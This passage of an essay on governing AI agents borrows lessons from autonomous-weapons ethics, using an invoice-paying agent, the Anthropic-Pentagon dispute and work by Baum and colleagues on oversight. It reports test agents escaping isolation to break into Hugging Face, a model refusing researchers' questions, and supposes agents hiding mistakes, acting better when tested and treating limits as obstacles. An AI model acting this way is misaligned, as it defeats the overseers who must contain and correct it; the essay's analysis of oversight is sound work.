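Writers on autonomous weapons also learned to look for human control before and after the moment of firing. The software company controls the design of the invoice agent, and can build in the limits and a system that accurately records what the agent does. The finance director controls the authorisation when she decides how much the agent may spend. A clerk controls the operation when he deals with doubtful invoices in the morning.

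These people may still fail to deal with a weakness that one of them knows about. The software company may know that the agent misreads handwritten invoices but think that choosing which invoices to give it is the customer's job. The director may assume that it reads every invoice correctly. The coastal radar case had the same problem, since the programmers knew the aircraft's weakness and the officer didn't. At least one person needs to know what the agent can't do and accept that she will have to answer for the results. That person should probably be the director, since she can refuse to switch the agent on.

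The Pentagon dispute was largely about how much control belongs at the design stage. Anthropic wanted the developer to set some limits. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) denied wanting any part in operational decisions and said these limits concerned only broad areas of use. The appeals court considered the operator's side and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and it feared for soldiers' lives if the model refused during an operation.

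A missile battery that refuses to fire at friendly aircraft is safer than one that doesn't, but no army would buy one whose manufacturer could secretly change which aircraft count as friendly. The reasonable solution is to write the restrictions into the contract, test them before use and change them only with notice. Judge Lin found that Anthropic couldn't access its models once they were running in national security systems, which removes part of the worry about secret changes, though the company still trains each new version.

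Developers will probably build fewer restrictions into their systems if buyers treat every restriction as a defect. Seventeen former national security officials made this argument in support of Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They wrote that no company can keep its promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

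### Following instructions and missing the point

The four practices mostly keep an agent from doing what it shouldn't. Baum and colleagues want more than this, and rework the Delft account of meaningful human control for agents. Tracking, the condition that a system respond to the relevant human reasons, is harder for an agent to satisfy because the important reasons may apply to a whole week's work but not to any single action within it.

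Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Whenever it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, perhaps that the time is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so after a week most of the people it has turned away are students who needed supervision. The leader would have objected to this pattern, although no single refusal was wrong. In the terms that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used for cars, the agent tracked her proximal reasons, such as keeping an existing appointment, but missed a distal one, her aim of supervising her students.

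Supervising the agent more closely wouldn't solve the problem. If the leader approves every message, she has delegated almost nothing. If she only reviews the pattern every month, the students will have already lost their supervision by the time she sees a problem. Baum and colleagues draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning. They expect monitoring to be the least effective of these with an agent, so they put more effort into planning and teaching beforehand and into learning afterwards.

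The leader would start with what they call a "normative agenda", which contains four kinds of instruction. For the invoice agent, it might include:

- *Purposes.* Pay what the company owes on time, but keep enough in the account for wages.
- *Authorisation boundaries.* Stay within the limits on payees, amounts and hours.
- *Considerations.* Remember that a small supplier may need its money sooner than a large one.
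- *Escalation triggers.* Ask a person if an invoice is twice its usual size, or if payments to one supplier have tripled in a month.

Suppose the company leaves out the considerations. Large suppliers offer discounts for early payment, so the agent pays them first and pays the bakery that supplies the canteen on the last permitted day every month. Every payment is within the rules, but the company may lose the bakery as a supplier. The finance director would see the pattern when she reviewed the month's payments together, and would add the consideration she had forgotten.

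Baum and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a complete agenda at the first attempt, so they describe a repeated cycle of instructing, running and inspecting. They also use the principal's role to answer the question of whose reasons a system should track, which the Delft philosophers left open. The finance director has duties to the company, its staff and its suppliers because of her job, and those duties supply most of the agenda. The account is therefore limited to cases where somebody holds such a role.

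A bank can enforce a spending cap, but nothing outside the agent can make it treat the bakery kindly. That depends on whether the agent responds to the instruction, and whether it still does in the fifth hour. Baum and colleagues treat this as a question for experiments. They think a high-risk agent shouldn't be in use until the director can express her reasons in a form it follows, inspect what it did, and correct it in time. This is stricter than what most writers on oversight conclude, and it seems right, though a company that has already paid for its agent may be biased on this question.

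### Commanding instead of controlling

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would drop the word "control" for advanced military systems. They think "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. They note that the UN expert group now writes of "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

Australian military doctrine treats control as authority over part of what subordinates do, used mainly to ensure that they carry out orders. Command is broader and consists of responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability. Hepworth and colleagues' model is mission command, a Prussian practice that many Western armies have adopted. The commander explains the purpose of the operation, the result she wants and how much risk she accepts. Her subordinates then decide for themselves how to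 achieve that result.

Giving an agent a goal and a limit works better than giving it a list of permitted steps. An agent told to "pay what we owe without running short for wages" could postpone a payment that a fixed schedule would send. Calling this "command" also makes it clear that the person who delegates the work remains responsible for it.

But mission command rests on trust and shared understanding, and Baum and colleagues explain why these are hard to get from an AI system. A manager can ask a new employee whether he understands why something matters, and the employee has usually learned much of this from his training and colleagues. An AI agent may give the right answer, but that answer may not affect what it does next. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. The word "command" could therefore encourage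 people to trust agents more than the evidence justifies. The finance director should state her purpose as a commander would, but also keep the bank's limits.

### When the system isn't a tool

Weapons ethics mostly assumes that a machine either does what its makers and users set it up to do or malfunctions. The Phalanx may fire at the wrong object, but it doesn't try to fire after the crew have switched it off. Sparrow imagined a weapon with reasons of its own, but the people who wrote the rules armies use for limits and review had ordinary machines in mind.

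In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The test was supposed to isolate them. This was not obedience, and "malfunction" is a poor description because the agents did something difficult competently. An advanced system might also mislead its overseers, for example by hiding a mistake or by behaving better when it detects a test.

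Three other assumptions are shakier for AI agents than for weapons:

- *An identifiable user.* An officer launches a weapon. The invoice agent has a software supplier, a model developer and a finance director, and it may soon be dealing with a supplier's agent that has its own.
- *A bounded act.* An attack has a beginning and an end, whereas the agent that neglected the bakery did so gradually over many payments.
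- *A settled body of law.* The laws of war already say whom soldiers may attack. Payments have fairly clear law too, but no comparable body of rules tells an agent which students to turn away, and Amodei's point about surveillance was that the existing law had not caught up.

Someone could reasonably think these differences are decisive. Each of the four practices relies on a person setting a limit and on the machine either keeping to it or failing in a way that tests can reveal. A capable system pursuing a goal might treat the limit as another obstacle. It might pass the review because it recognised that it was being reviewed, and its commander couldn't be expected to know what it had concealed. On this view, the practices would work only for simple agents, which hardly need them.

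The other view is that these are differences of degree. Commanders have always had subordinates who disobey and lie, and command responsibility exists because of them. Companies have long employed dishonest bookkeepers too, so they don't let the person who makes the payments also check the bank statement. The weapons debate never had neat boundaries. Roff and Moyes admitted that the law doesn't fix the size of an attack. A single strike may involve many people, and states have argued for more than a decade about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons.

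The comparison with bookkeepers is helpful but incomplete. A bookkeeper fears dismissal or prison, and a company can't threaten an agent in the same way. If the company checks the agent with a second copy of the same model, the two may share a weakness, as two careless human reviewers might. An agent can also try thousands of ways around a rule in the time a person takes to try one.

How well the weapons practices carry over depends largely on whether an agent can reach whatever enforces its limits. The bank's cap of £100,000 holds even if the invoice agent tries to spend more, provided the agent can't change the bank's records or persuade an employee to raise the cap. Such an agent differs from an autonomous weapon only in degree, and the weapons practices are worth copying almost unchanged. But if an agent is good at breaking into computers, or has wide access to the systems that are supposed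 to contain it, its limits are only as strong as the weakest of those systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, but the isolation failed.

For agents like those, the most useful lesson from weapons governance may be that a review can end in a decision not to use the system. A state that finds it can't use a weapon lawfully is supposed to forgo it, however useful it would be. Baum and colleagues reach the same conclusion about agents that nobody can properly oversee. The Pentagon's waiver for urgent need shows how easily an exception can weaken such a rule, and a company that thinks its rivals are about to release a similar agent can always claim an urgent need.
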